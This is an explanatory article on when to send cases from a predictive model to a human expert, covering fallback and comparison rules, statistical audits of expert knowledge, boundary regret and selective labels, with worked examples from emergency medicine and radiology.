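# Human expertise as a fallback or a complement in high-stakes AI decisions

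## Two ways to use an expert beside a model

Hospitals, courts, banks and content moderators often have both a human expert and a predictive model, which turns recorded data into a score or a probability, to judge the same case. Researchers have studied for decades how to divide cases between the two or combine their judgements, and their answers differ mainly in the role they give the expert. One approach uses the expert as a fallback for cases in which the model is likely to fail. Another treats expertise as a second body of knowledge, worth using wherever it is good, including on easy cases.

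Emergency departments show the difference. Clinicians who see a patient with chest pain often calculate the HEART score, which gives zero to two points for each of five items: history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total below 4 counts as low risk, and most such patients go home. Physicians also form their own judgment of the patient. In *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026) examined 33,392 low-risk patients at six emergency departments. Physicians sent 31,291 of them home and admitted the other 2,101 despite the score. Within 30 days, 1.90% of the admitted patients and 0.26% of those sent home had died, had a heart attack or undergone a procedure to open or bypass a coronary artery.

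Admission itself may explain part of that gap. Procedures made up 29 of the 40 events among admitted patients, and patients already in the hospital are more likely to get one. Heart attacks were about equally rare in both groups, but 0.48% of admitted patients died, compared with 0.06% of those not admitted. Admitted patients still had roughly five times the odds of an event after the researchers adjusted for the score, age, heart failure and kidney disease, so the physicians seem to have known something that the score did not include.

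If the hospital uses its physicians as a fallback, it relies on the score alone for low-risk cases and sends a physician the rest, which were 14,489 of the 47,881 patients in the study who had a score on file. Her work is harder per patient, and nobody asks her about the 2,101 low-risk patients she would have kept in hospital. If the hospital instead treats her judgement as knowledge in its own right, she also has to review the low-risk cases and stay alert through tens of thousands of patients, more than 99% of whom will be fine.

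### The basic terms

A model's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Referring a case means handing it from the model to the expert, which much of the literature calls "deferring". The expert share is the percentage of cases that the expert decides, about 30% in the fallback version of the chest-pain example.

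Calibration describes averages, so an expert can still tell apart cases to which a calibrated model gives the same number. The HEART score gives points rather than probabilities, but a score below 4 can be read as a forecast, made with 99.64% confidence, of no event within 30 days. That forecast was exactly calibrated for the low-risk group as a whole, since 0.36% had an event. The physicians split the same group into one part where the forecast held for 98.10% and another where it held for 99.74%.

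Complementarity means that an expert and a model together do better than either does alone, so beating the unaided expert is not enough. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 25 invented cases. The AI gets 13 wrong and the human 15, but both are wrong on only 5. An imaginary rule that picks the right answer whenever either party offers one would therefore get 20 right, while the AI alone gets 12. The gain depends on where the errors fall. If the human's ten right answers had all been on cases that the AI also got right, the error rates would be the same, but the rule would get only 12 right, no better than the AI alone.

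Real gaps can be narrower. On the wildlife photographs used in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), the model alone reached 97.2%, an individual volunteer 96.1% and the ideal chooser 99.4%. The ideal is also hard to approach. In most of the experiments that Hemmer and colleagues reviewed, the human with AI help still did worse than the AI alone.

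### The reject option

The fallback idea comes from pattern recognition. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer, and the general relation between how often it errs and how often it declines. For example, a machine that reads hand-printed forms can pass ambiguous characters to a typist. This lets fewer errors into the database but gives the typist more to key in, and the threshold for passing characters on sets the balance between the two.

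The arithmetic assumes that every referral incurs the same loss, whatever the case, as *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) makes explicit. If a mistake incurs a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of 0.1, the system should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%. The calculation doesn't account for how well the typist can read this particular smudge.

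A reject option refers cases on which the model's confidence is low, regardless of how well the expert handles them. This may be harmless for smudges but often isn't for diagnosis. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that detects melanoma but is inaccurate on unpigmented tumours. A reject option would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's unreliable answer. Where the doctor knows an illness well, it can be better to refer a case even when the model's confidence is fairly high. They also showed that the reject option is a special case of their own method, learning to defer, and that the two are equivalent when the expert's expected loss is the same on every case.

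### From two positions to four

The contrast between fallback and complement used here comes from Pradier, Zazo and colleagues (2021), in *Preferential Mixture-of-Experts*. They described earlier learning-to-defer systems as triage tools, which send a medical expert only the most critical decisions and leave most to the model. Their own system treats human expertise as complementary and relies on it as much as possible, except where the human rules are inadequate. The expert in their work is a set of written rules, such as guidelines on HIV drugs. This changes what the expert's share of decisions means, because a guideline can decide 60% of cases without the pay and rest a physician would need to do the same.

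The distinction is useful, but two positions are too few to hold the methods people actually use.

| Position | Who decides a case | What the designer must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback rule | The expert if the model's confidence is below a threshold, otherwise the model | The model's accuracy on the case |
| Comparison rule | Whichever party is more likely to be right on it | The model's accuracy and the expert's |
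| Expert-first rule | The expert, unless the model is clearly better | Both accuracies, and how big a lead counts as clear |
| Merging | A formula or a person combines the two judgements into one | How the two parties' errors relate |

Learning to defer often belongs in the second row, though calling it "triage" obscures this. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, if all errors count equally, accuracy is highest when the expert gets every case they are at least as likely as the model to get right. This rule doesn't cap the expert's share of cases or single out critical ones, so a strong expert beside a weak model would get nearly every case. In Pradier and colleagues' own HIV experiment, the two learning-to-defer systems gave the human rules an average weight of more than half.

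The comparison rule and the expert-first rule differ mostly in how they treat near-ties. If the guideline and the model are equally accurate for some group of patients, training under the comparison rule can assign that group to either one. Pradier and colleagues object that a sufficiently flexible model may then handle cases for which the guideline was adequate, so nobody learns where the guideline works. They propose stating an explicit preference for the human rules and limiting how much performance can be lost by following it.

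The name of a method is a poor guide to which rule a system follows, so it is safer to check what information went into the decision to refer. Bondi and colleagues group the reject option and learning to defer together as selective prediction. Their system refers a photograph based on the model's score alone, as a fallback rule does, but they chose the cut-offs using records of what human labellers had got right.

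Any rule that uses the expert's accuracy requires measuring it, which is difficult. People may judge referred cases differently from others. In the same study, participants were more accurate on referred photographs when they knew that the AI had referred them and did not see its prediction. Accuracy figures from experts working alone can therefore mislead. The choice of what counts as an error can also mislead. If each admission in the chest-pain study counts as a forecast of an event, the physicians were wrong about 2,141 low-risk patients and the score about only 120. A comparison rule that treats an unnecessary night in hospital as equal to a missed death would therefore use the score for the whole group.

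The first three rules are forms of what Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, call delegation, in which one party makes the final judgement and the other's knowledge of that case goes unused. Merging uses what both know. The simplest way to merge is by a fixed rule. A clinic can diagnose a disease only when human and algorithm both find it, which cuts false alarms and may do better than the human alone where the disease is rare. Or it can accept a positive finding from either, which may do better than the algorithm alone where the disease is common. More often a person does the merging, as when a physician reads the model's output and then decides. The designer can still choose when to show that output, which can make decisions worse as well as better. *Should I stay or should I show* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) leaves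 every decision with the human and trains a policy to choose the cases in which showing additional information, such as a model's prediction, should improve that decision.

### Where an expert's advantage comes from

None of these arrangements can achieve complementarity if the expert and the model make the same mistakes. Hemmer and colleagues trace differences between human and model mistakes to two sources.

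The expert and the model may have different information. An image model receives the pixels of an X-ray, while the radiologist may also have talked to the patient or read the medical record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from emergency medicine. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which helps to decide whether a patient with gastrointestinal bleeding can go home, omits whether the patient takes blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, and a physician can ask about them. Psychologists call the extreme version a "broken leg" case, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema when he has just broken his leg. The model can also have information that the person lacks. For example, a driving-assistance system may use laser-sensor readings that the driver never sees.

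The expert and the model may instead have the same information but different abilities. People can pick up a task after a few examples and apply a general understanding of how the physical and social world works. Models need far more examples, but they process huge quantities of data and respond to variations too small for people to notice.

Better training on the same data can erode an expert's advantage in ability, and models are improving so quickly that a measurement of that advantage from a few years ago may already be out of date. Such training can't supply a fact that nobody recorded, so an expert's advantage in information lasts until someone adds the missing field to the form. For blood thinners, adding that field may be easier than using any referral rule.

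### Well understood and well covered

People arguing about routine cases often conflate cases the profession understands well with cases the model's data covers well. The profession understands a case well if expert rules have a good record on it or if experts agree. The model's data covers it well if the training set contains many similar cases. A rare poisoning with a known antidote is well understood, but a hospital's records may contain only three examples. Conversely, a bank may have a million loan files of a type on which its loan officers regularly disagree. So "this is routine, let the model do it" and "this is routine, follow the guideline" can both sound sensible, but they may refer to different cases.

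*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. The first is ambiguity, where the recorded features do not separate the possible answers or the model has the wrong form for the problem. More data of the same sort will not help. The second is novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. Models often extrapolate badly to such cases, and their own confidence scores may not reflect this. Designers usually handle novelty with a separate filter that measures how far a case lies from the training data. Without such a filter, a fallback rule can fail to send a rare poisoning to the expert who would recognise it.

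Pradier and colleagues found human rules most useful where data were sparse and the model's predictions less accurate. That is a good reason to consult experts on such cases, but a well-built fallback rule would refer many of them anyway. The expert-first position is harder to defend for cases that both the profession and the data cover well. Low-risk chest pain is close to such a case, because clinicians have an established score for it and the score's reassurance proved correct for more than 99% of patients. The physicians still added something, but it is less clear how long they will continue to do so. Wang and colleagues found that recorded clinical features explained most of the decisions to admit, and a model that also used repeat troponin tests and kidney disease might reproduce part of what the physicians knew.

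## Test whether the expert knows something that would change the decision

Before choosing among these arrangements, an organisation has to find out whether its experts have anything to add. The audit first looks for residual expertise, which is information in the experts' judgements that a model cannot extract from its own data. It then estimates decision value, which is how much the expected result improves because that information changes what somebody does. Decision value can be zero even when experts have a lot of residual expertise.

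Comparing the expert's accuracy with the model's answers neither question. Alur and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is the sum of two quantities plus some noise. The model is given only the first quantity and uses it well. The expert sees both, but notices only whether each is above or below zero. The model can be far more accurate, yet the expert still has information about the second quantity that no model trained only on the first could provide. An expert who ignored the second quantity would also be less accurate than the model, so accuracy alone would not show which expert was worth keeping.

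### Patients with identical records

A simple test is to compare pairs of patients whose recorded data are identical. Any model that uses only those data must give both patients the same prediction, but a physician may admit one and send the other home. If the admitted patient is usually the one who needed a bed, the physician knows something that isn't in the record.

Alur and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test. The auditor pairs patients who are as alike as possible on the recorded data and counts the expert's errors. Then the auditor tosses a coin for each pair and, on heads, swaps the expert's two decisions but leaves the outcomes in place. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how well the expert would have done if the decisions within each pair had been arbitrary. The p-value is roughly the share of the 1,000 shuffled data sets with no more errors than the real one. The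 null hypothesis is that the expert's decisions and the outcomes are independent given the recorded data.

The study applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The recorded data were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score. A patient counted as needing admission if they required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

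The physicians' decisions were accurate only 55% of the time, because they admitted 86% of the patients when only about 42% had one of these outcomes. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been accurate 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed a bed, compared with the physicians' 99%. A cut-off of 7 would have raised accuracy to 79% but caught only 73% of those patients.

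By contrast, the swap test suggested that the physicians were not guessing. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical records, exchanging the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. If the physicians had been guessing within pairs, the 44 informative pairs should have split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 42 to 2 would have been very unlikely (p < 0.001). The result holds however one weighs the two kinds of mistake, since every harmful exchange adds one missed patient and one unnecessary admission.

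This is strong evidence that the physicians knew something beyond the nine inputs, but weaker evidence about how much they knew, because so few pairs were informative. A negative result would be even harder to interpret, because the test has few informative pairs when experts make the same decision for nearly everyone. When Alur and colleagues used only 100 pairs, six were informative and the p-value was 0.061, so an auditor who stopped there might have concluded that the physicians added nothing.

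### Groups that look the same to every model

There are often too few patients with identical records to compare. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same patients by the nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of members. Pooling the groups can show that physicians add something on average, but a hospital also wants to know which patients to show to a physician. Testing all 669 groups separately will produce false discoveries unless the standard of proof for each is so strict that small groups can seldom meet it.

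They also tried the opposite extreme, grouping patients by total score. The physicians' decisions remained informative at most score levels, including scores of 6 to 11 and those on either side of the recommended admission threshold of 2. These groups are large enough to study, but the finding is only that the physicians seem to add information beyond the total score. A better model might extract that information from the same nine inputs.

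The compromise is to specify a class of models, such as every decision tree up to a certain depth, and look for groups of cases within which no model in the class can tell who will have the outcome. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, define these groups with covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and zero when they have no linear relationship. Write X for the recorded data, Y for the outcome and f(X) for a model's prediction. A group is indistinguishable, up to a small tolerance α, if every model f in the class satisfies

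|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group.

Members of a group may differ in many recorded ways, but no model in the class can use those differences to predict outcomes much better. In the bleeding data, trees of depth three or less reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics to 7 groups.

With only a few models, the auditor can easily find the groups by putting together cases to which each model gives nearly the same prediction, since a prediction that does not vary cannot covary with anything. For an infinite class of models, a procedure called boosting builds up a single predictor until no model in the class can noticeably improve on it among cases the predictor scores alike. Those sets of similarly scored cases become the groups.

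The next step uses the expert's opinion, Ŷ, which is a number from 0 to 1. For each group, the auditor fits a regression that predicts outcomes from the expert's opinions in past cases. When a new case arrives, the auditor uses its group's regression to turn the expert's opinion into a prediction. If opinions in a group have no relationship to outcomes, the regression gives them zero weight and predicts the group's average outcome.

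Alur and colleagues proved that, within each group and for every model f in the class,

(squared error of the regression) + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ (squared error of f) + 2α.

The proof compares the models and the regression with a baseline that always predicts the group's average outcome. A model can beat this baseline only if its predictions covary with the outcome, so no model in the class can beat it by more than 2α. The regression beats the baseline by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the expert's opinions. Because those opinions lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 1/4, so the regression's improvement is at least four times the squared covariance.

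Suppose half the patients in a group are ill. The expert calls half of them ill, and 70% of both the "ill" and "not ill" calls are right. The covariance between the expert's calls and the patients' conditions is then 0.10. Predicting the group average for every patient gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Regressing on the expert's calls lowers it to 0.21, an improvement of exactly 4 × 0.10². The theorem assumes exact knowledge of the groups and regressions, so the guarantee is looser with real data.

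The audit's conclusion depends on the class of models it considers. In one experiment, people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had got out. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, while a predictor that no decision tree of depth five or less could much improve on was right 72.2% of the time. The people's guesses were still informative within each of the three groups that the predictor produced. But the trees used 33 features extracted from each photograph, whereas the participants saw the photograph itself, so they might have nothing to add to a modern image model's predictions.

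### What the radiologists could see

Alur, Raghavan and Shah applied the same method to chest X-rays. They tested eight models from a public competition's leaderboard on 500 images for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. They treated the majority vote of five radiologists as the correct answer and audited three other radiologists. Over all 500 images, these three did no better than the models.

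All eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 of the images (29.6%), so they could not distinguish which of these patients had the condition. The radiologists could to some extent. The first recognised 84.0% of the patients who had a collapse and cleared 42.9% of those who did not, the second 72.6% and 47.6%, and the third 93.4% and 19.0%. All three outperformed every algorithm on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely yes-or-no answers track the truth and is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. The pattern was similar for two of the four other conditions, and there were too few data to tell for the remaining two. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so a physician who had also met the patient might do better.

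But a better correlation need not mean better decisions. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The algorithms predicted a collapsed lung for every patient, so they were right 106 times. The first and third radiologists were each right 107 times, and the second only 97 times. Letting the second radiologist overrule the algorithms would have avoided 20 false alarms but missed 29 collapsed lungs. That radiologist's opinion was informative, but 29 of the 49 patients the radiologist cleared had the condition, so a hospital that weighed both errors equally and knew nothing else about these patients should still have treated all 49, as the algorithms recommended.

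### When an opinion is worth asking for

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) measures boundary regret, which such an audit leaves out. Boundary regret is the loss from sticking with the model's recommended action after hearing the expert.

Let b be the model's probability that the patient is ill. Each available action has an expected reward under b, and V(b) is the reward of the best one. Call that best action a, and write R(a, b) for its expected reward, so that V(b) = R(a, b). Once the expert has given an opinion, the probability moves to b′, and

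boundary regret = V(b′) − R(a, b′).

This is zero if a is still the best action and positive if another action has overtaken it.

The value of consulting the expert is the average of V(b′) over the opinions the expert might give, minus V(b). This equals the average boundary regret. By the rules of probability, the possible values of b′ must average to b before anyone asks the expert. The expected reward of a fixed action is a weighted sum of probabilities, so it averages in the same way, and the average of R(a, b′) is R(a, b), which is V(b). Replacing V(b) with the average of R(a, b′) turns the value of consulting into the average of V(b′) − R(a, b′). Consulting therefore has value only if the expert might say something that would make a different action better. Decision theorists have long known versions of this identity, and Shah and colleagues also verified it in Lean 4, a program that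 checks proofs. Their contribution was to turn it into an audit of individual cases and readers.

For example, suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of disease at 40%. The expert's opinion will raise the estimate to 70% with probability 0.4 or lower it to 20% with probability 0.6, which average to 40%. Suppose also that a correct decision has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0, so treatment is better when the risk is above 1/2. Without the expert, the patient goes untreated, for an expected reward of 0.60. If the expert raises the risk to 70%, treating has an expected reward of 0.70 and not treating has 0.30, a boundary regret of 0.40. If the expert lowers it to 20%, not treating is still the better choice, so the regret is zero. Consulting the expert therefore raises the expected reward by 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16.

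Suppose instead that treating a sick patient earns 5 and leaving a healthy one alone earns 1. Treatment is then the better choice whenever the risk is above 1/6. It is already the better choice at the model's estimate of 40%, and it remains so whether the expert moves that estimate to 70% or 20%. The consultation is worth nothing because it can't change the decision, even though the expert knows as much as before and still reduces the forecast's average squared error from 0.24 to 0.18. An expert who could sometimes lower the estimate to 10% would be worth asking, because 10% is below the treatment threshold.

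The same reasoning applies to the low-risk chest-pain patients in the previous section, whose risk of a serious event was 0.36% on average but 1.90% among the 2,101 the physicians admitted. If admission is worthwhile above a risk of 1%, everyone would be sent home based on the score alone, and the physicians' judgement changes the decision for those 2,101 patients. If admission is worthwhile only above 3%, they should be sent home too.

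*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines value more generally, so that the calculation works in either direction. The value of further information is the amount it adds to the best payoff obtainable from one party's decisions alone. To estimate this, an analyst trains one predictor of the outcome on those decisions and another on the decisions plus the information, then compares the payoffs from acting on each.

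In the chest X-ray demonstration, radiologists' reports added value to each of five image models, and each model added value to the reports. But the payoff rewarded any improvement in the stated probability, even one that crossed no decision threshold. The result therefore shows that the reports and the models each had information the other lacked, but not whether any patient would have received different care.

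Guo and colleagues also tested whether their measure could predict which of two models would help people more. They asked 421 online participants to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a model. The two models were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had made unintelligible to participants. That model reduced participants' average error by 6.24 percentage points, and the other reduced it by 5.96. With a display that highlighted where the model had information participants lacked, the reductions were 6.94 and 5.31 points. The measure correctly predicted which model would help more, although the choice of model made little practical difference without the display.

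Figures like these are upper bounds because they assume that whoever makes the final decision combines the information perfectly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that people may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight. The cost of the consultation must also be subtracted. If an hour of a specialist's time costs more than 0.16 in the units of the example above, the hospital should not ask even when the threshold is 1/2.

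### Five radiologists under three sets of rewards

Shah and colleagues tested the distinction on chest X-rays, using a standard image classifier and five board-certified radiologists who each looked for five conditions. This gave 25 reader-task pairs, each evaluated on about 350 images. For each pair, the other four radiologists' votes served as the ground truth, so no reader was judged against their own answers. They used a regression to estimate how the probability of disease should change after the reader said yes or no.

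They then varied only the rewards. In the first setting, both kinds of right answer earned the same reward, which put the threshold at 1/2. In the second, finding disease earned five times as much as clearing a healthy patient, which lowered the threshold to 1/6. The third setting reversed those weights and raised the threshold to 5/6.

Each pair's images were ranked once by how much the reader's answer improved the prediction and once by boundary regret. The average correlation between the two rankings was +0.477 with equal rewards, −0.051 with the low threshold and −0.112 with the high one. The last average covers only 7 pairs because no image in the other 18 had any boundary regret. Strong disagreement between reader and model did not reliably indicate boundary regret either. Among the tenth of images on which they disagreed most, an average of 97.4% had zero boundary regret under the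 high threshold, compared with 11.2% under equal rewards.

The drop in correlation from the first setting deserves more weight than the minus signs. When Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis with six versions of the classifier and eight readers, the correlations were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056. Predictive knowledge correlated moderately with decision value when the threshold was among the probabilities the model often gave, and weakly or not at all when it was elsewhere.

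A hospital with few radiologists must choose which images they review. Shah and colleagues compared several ways of choosing, with review limits from 5% to 50% of the images. The table gives the average gain in reward per image over no review when 20% of the images could be reviewed.

| How images were chosen for review | Equal rewards (threshold 1/2) | Finding disease earns 5 times as much (1/6) | Clearing the healthy earns 5 times as much (5/6) |
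|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 0.1638 | 0.1914 | 0.0025 |
| Closest to the treatment threshold | 0.1438 | 0.1889 | 0.0029 |
| Model most uncertain | 0.1438 | 0.1486 | 0.0000 |
| Largest expected improvement in prediction | 0.0915 | 0.1286 | 0.0000 |
| Classifier trained to refer cases | 0.0697 | 0.1879 | 0.0017 |
| At random | 0.0761 | 0.1089 | 0.0006 |

With equal rewards, choosing images by boundary regret did better than choosing them by closeness to the threshold in 22 of the 25 pairs and worse in one. In the second setting the two methods tied in 18 pairs, and in the third there was almost nothing to gain by any method. Choosing images by how much the reader would improve the prediction, as one would based on an audit of residual expertise alone, did much worse than boundary regret in the first two settings.

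The fallback rule performed fairly well. With equal rewards, the images closest to the threshold are those where the model is least confident, and reviewing them captured 88% of the gain from boundary regret without any data about the readers. With unequal rewards, adjusting for the threshold mattered more than modelling the readers. The trained classifier's poor result in the first column is weak evidence against training models to refer cases, since replacing the classifier with a small decision tree raised the gain from 0.0697 to 0.1523.

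The gains are so large partly because the model's own decisions were poor. In the second setting, they scored about 0.77 per image before any review. If a share p of patients is ill, calling every image positive scores 5p and calling every image negative scores 1 − p, and the better of these is never below 0.83. The model therefore did worse than the better of two rules that ignore the image. Shah and colleagues had adjusted the model's probabilities beforehand, but evidently not by enough. The regression that added the reader's answer could also correct a general bias in those probabilities, so some of the benefit credited to radiologists probably came from that correction, which didn't require a radiologist. An auditor should recalibrate the model first and then measure what the expert adds.

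### How the audit can mislead

Both parts of the audit require each patient's true outcome, but often the expert's decision determines whether anyone finds it out. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients with identical records have a blood clot, and a physician chooses 50 of the 100 for a scan at random. The scans find about five clots, and the hospital's records list the unscanned patients with clots as healthy. In the data, about 10% of the scanned patients and none of the unscanned ones have a clot, so the physician appears to have residual expertise despite choosing at random. Leaving out the unscanned patients does not help, because then there is nobody to compare the scanned ones with.

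This is the problem of selective labels, which Shah and colleagues credit Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). It also distorts the model's apparent accuracy, because courts learn whether defendants reoffend on bail only if a judge releases them. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that figures based on released defendants may overstate accuracy if the detained defendants would not have reoffended.

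A common remedy gives extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. It works if, among people with the same recorded data, those with known outcomes are no different from those without. An expert with residual expertise breaks that condition by selecting on information that is not in the record. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) cautions that ignoring such hidden factors produces misleading evaluations. The remedy is therefore least reliable when the expert has the knowledge the audit is meant to detect.

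The bleeding study was less exposed to this problem than most. Emergency physicians decided whether to admit patients, but a gastrointestinal specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. Alur and colleagues say that this substantially mitigates the problem. Some of the problem remains, because a patient at home cannot have an urgent procedure in hospital, and their test does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

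A randomised trial gives stronger evidence. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains the approach with loans, drawing on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. A lender randomly assigns applications to officers with or without AI assistance, and observes repayment only on approved loans. Randomisation makes the proportion of applicants who would default the same in both groups, so the unknown outcomes cancel when the lender compares the groups. The comparison is valid only if repayment depends on whether the applicant got the loan, not on how the officer decided, and if one applicant's loan does not affect another's repayment.

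The same trial cannot show exactly how well the AI would do alone, because nobody knows what would have happened to applicants whom the officers refused and the AI would have accepted. If they make up 15% of all applicants and both kinds of error count equally, those cases alone could make the AI's overall error rate anything from 15 percentage points higher to 15 points lower than the officers'. Combining both arms of the trial narrows the range. For an organisation thinking of removing its experts, the size of this group is worth calculating first.

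Biased probabilities cause a different kind of error, because a small shift near the threshold can make a worthless consultation look valuable. Shah and colleagues simulated cases in which they knew the consultation's true value, then multiplied or divided the estimated odds by about 2.7, which turns a 40% risk into 64% or 20%. Without the shift, their method never rated a worthless consultation as valuable. In one simulation, shifting the model's probabilities caused this error in about half of the worthless cases. In another, where one safe action was always best, shifting the probabilities after consultation caused it in 23% or 40% of cases, depending on the direction. Good calibration on average protects only partly against this error, because the probabilities need to be accurate near the threshold.

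The rewards may be in dispute. A lender bears most of the loss from a bad loan and can see it in the accounts, but when it refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant bears the loss and no record of it exists. D'Amour recommends weighing the two errors explicitly for this reason. The expert's value also depends on which actions are available. In the example with a threshold of 1/6, the expert's opinion was worthless because the only choices were to treat or not. If there were also a milder treatment suited to patients at 20% risk, the same opinion could be useful.

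Using the wrong rewards changes which patients get human review. Shah and colleagues chose images for review as if both errors were equally bad, then scored the results with the fivefold reward for finding disease. With a budget of 20%, the average reward was 0.894 per image, compared with 0.961 when they chose images using the correct rewards, and the two selections had no images in common. They advise checking which groups of patients lose human review under a given set of rewards. An auditor can keep the estimates of what the experts know, repeat the selection with the rewards that patients, clinicians and managers each propose, and list the cases where the results differ.

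## Decide who handles each case

An audit can show that an expert's judgement would improve some decisions. The organisation then needs a rule for picking those cases in advance, because having an expert review every case saves no time.

### The rules as formulas

Write m(x) for the probability that the model is right on a case with recorded data x, and e(x) for the probability that the expert is right on it. Count each wrong answer as a loss of 1 and each referral as a loss of c, which covers the expert's time. If the model answers, the expected loss is 1 − m(x). If the expert answers, it is 1 − e(x) + c. Choosing the smaller loss gives the comparison rule, while the fallback rule leaves the expert out:

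- comparison rule: refer if e(x) − m(x) > c
- fallback rule: refer if m(x) < t, for some threshold t.

Mozannar and Sontag's proof that the comparison rule is the most accurate assumes that referrals are free. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) extends the proof to any cost per referral. The paper is about cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger one, but the algebra is the same when a person takes the larger model's place.

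The comparison rule reduces to Chow's threshold for the reject option, t = 1 − c, if e(x) = 1 on every case. The 90% threshold for the machine that reads hand-printed forms is therefore right only if the typist never makes a mistake. If the typist has a 97% chance of reading each character correctly, the threshold should be 87%. Some recent work still assumes a perfect reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does so to keep reviewer error from obscuring the effects of the threshold and the review budget.

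Many organisations have a fixed number of expert hours instead of a price per referral. If the experts have time for k cases, the fallback rule refers the k cases with the lowest m(x). The comparison rule refers the k with the largest e(x) − m(x), stopping early if the difference falls to zero. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that for each budget, some value of c produces the same referrals. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, call this value a shadow price, which is the accuracy gained by giving the expert one more case. A manager can use it to judge whether extra hours are worth paying for.

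If some errors are worse than others, expected losses replace the probabilities. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. Its illustrative losses are 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to review if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance exceeds 33%, so the two predictions need different confidence thresholds. Boundary regret extends the same reasoning to experts whose opinion is combined with the model's.

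### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 cases fall into four groups, with the invented figures below. The model's confidence in each case equals its accuracy in that group, so it is 95% for every case in group A, 90% in group B, and so on.

| Group | Cases | Model right | Expert right | Change in accuracy from referring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| B | 300 | 90% | 98% | +8 points |
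| C | 200 | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| D | 100 | 60% | 80% | +20 points |

The model alone gets 850 cases right (85.0%) and the expert alone gets 874 (87.4%). The expert has time for 300 referrals, so the fallback rule sends them groups C and D, where the model is least confident. The expert gets 20 more cases right than the model in D but 20 fewer in C, so the total stays at 850. Better calibration would not help, because the confidence figures are already exact. The rule gains nothing because it refers group C, where the expert is even less accurate than the model.

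Yu and colleagues prove that referring a fixed set of cases to the expert raises accuracy only if the expert is more accurate than the model on that set. In groups C and D together, the expert and the model are each right on 200 of 300 cases, so referring both groups would not raise accuracy.

The comparison rule starts with group D, where each referral adds an average of 0.20 right answers. It assigns the remaining 200 referrals to group B, where each adds 0.08, bringing the total to 886 right answers. Another 100 referrals would cover the rest of group B and raise the total to 894. Expert time beyond that would not increase the total.

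| Rule | Cases the expert decides | Which cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | None | 850 (85.0%) |
| Fallback | 100 | D | 870 (87.0%) |
| Fallback | 300 | C and D | 850 (85.0%) |
| Fallback | 600 | B, C and D | 874 (87.4%) |
| Comparison | 100 | D | 870 (87.0%) |
| Comparison | 300 | D and two-thirds of B | 886 (88.6%) |
| Comparison | 400 | B and D | 894 (89.4%) |
| Expert-first | 800 | A, B and D | 894 (89.4%) |
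| Expert alone | 1,000 | All | 874 (87.4%) |

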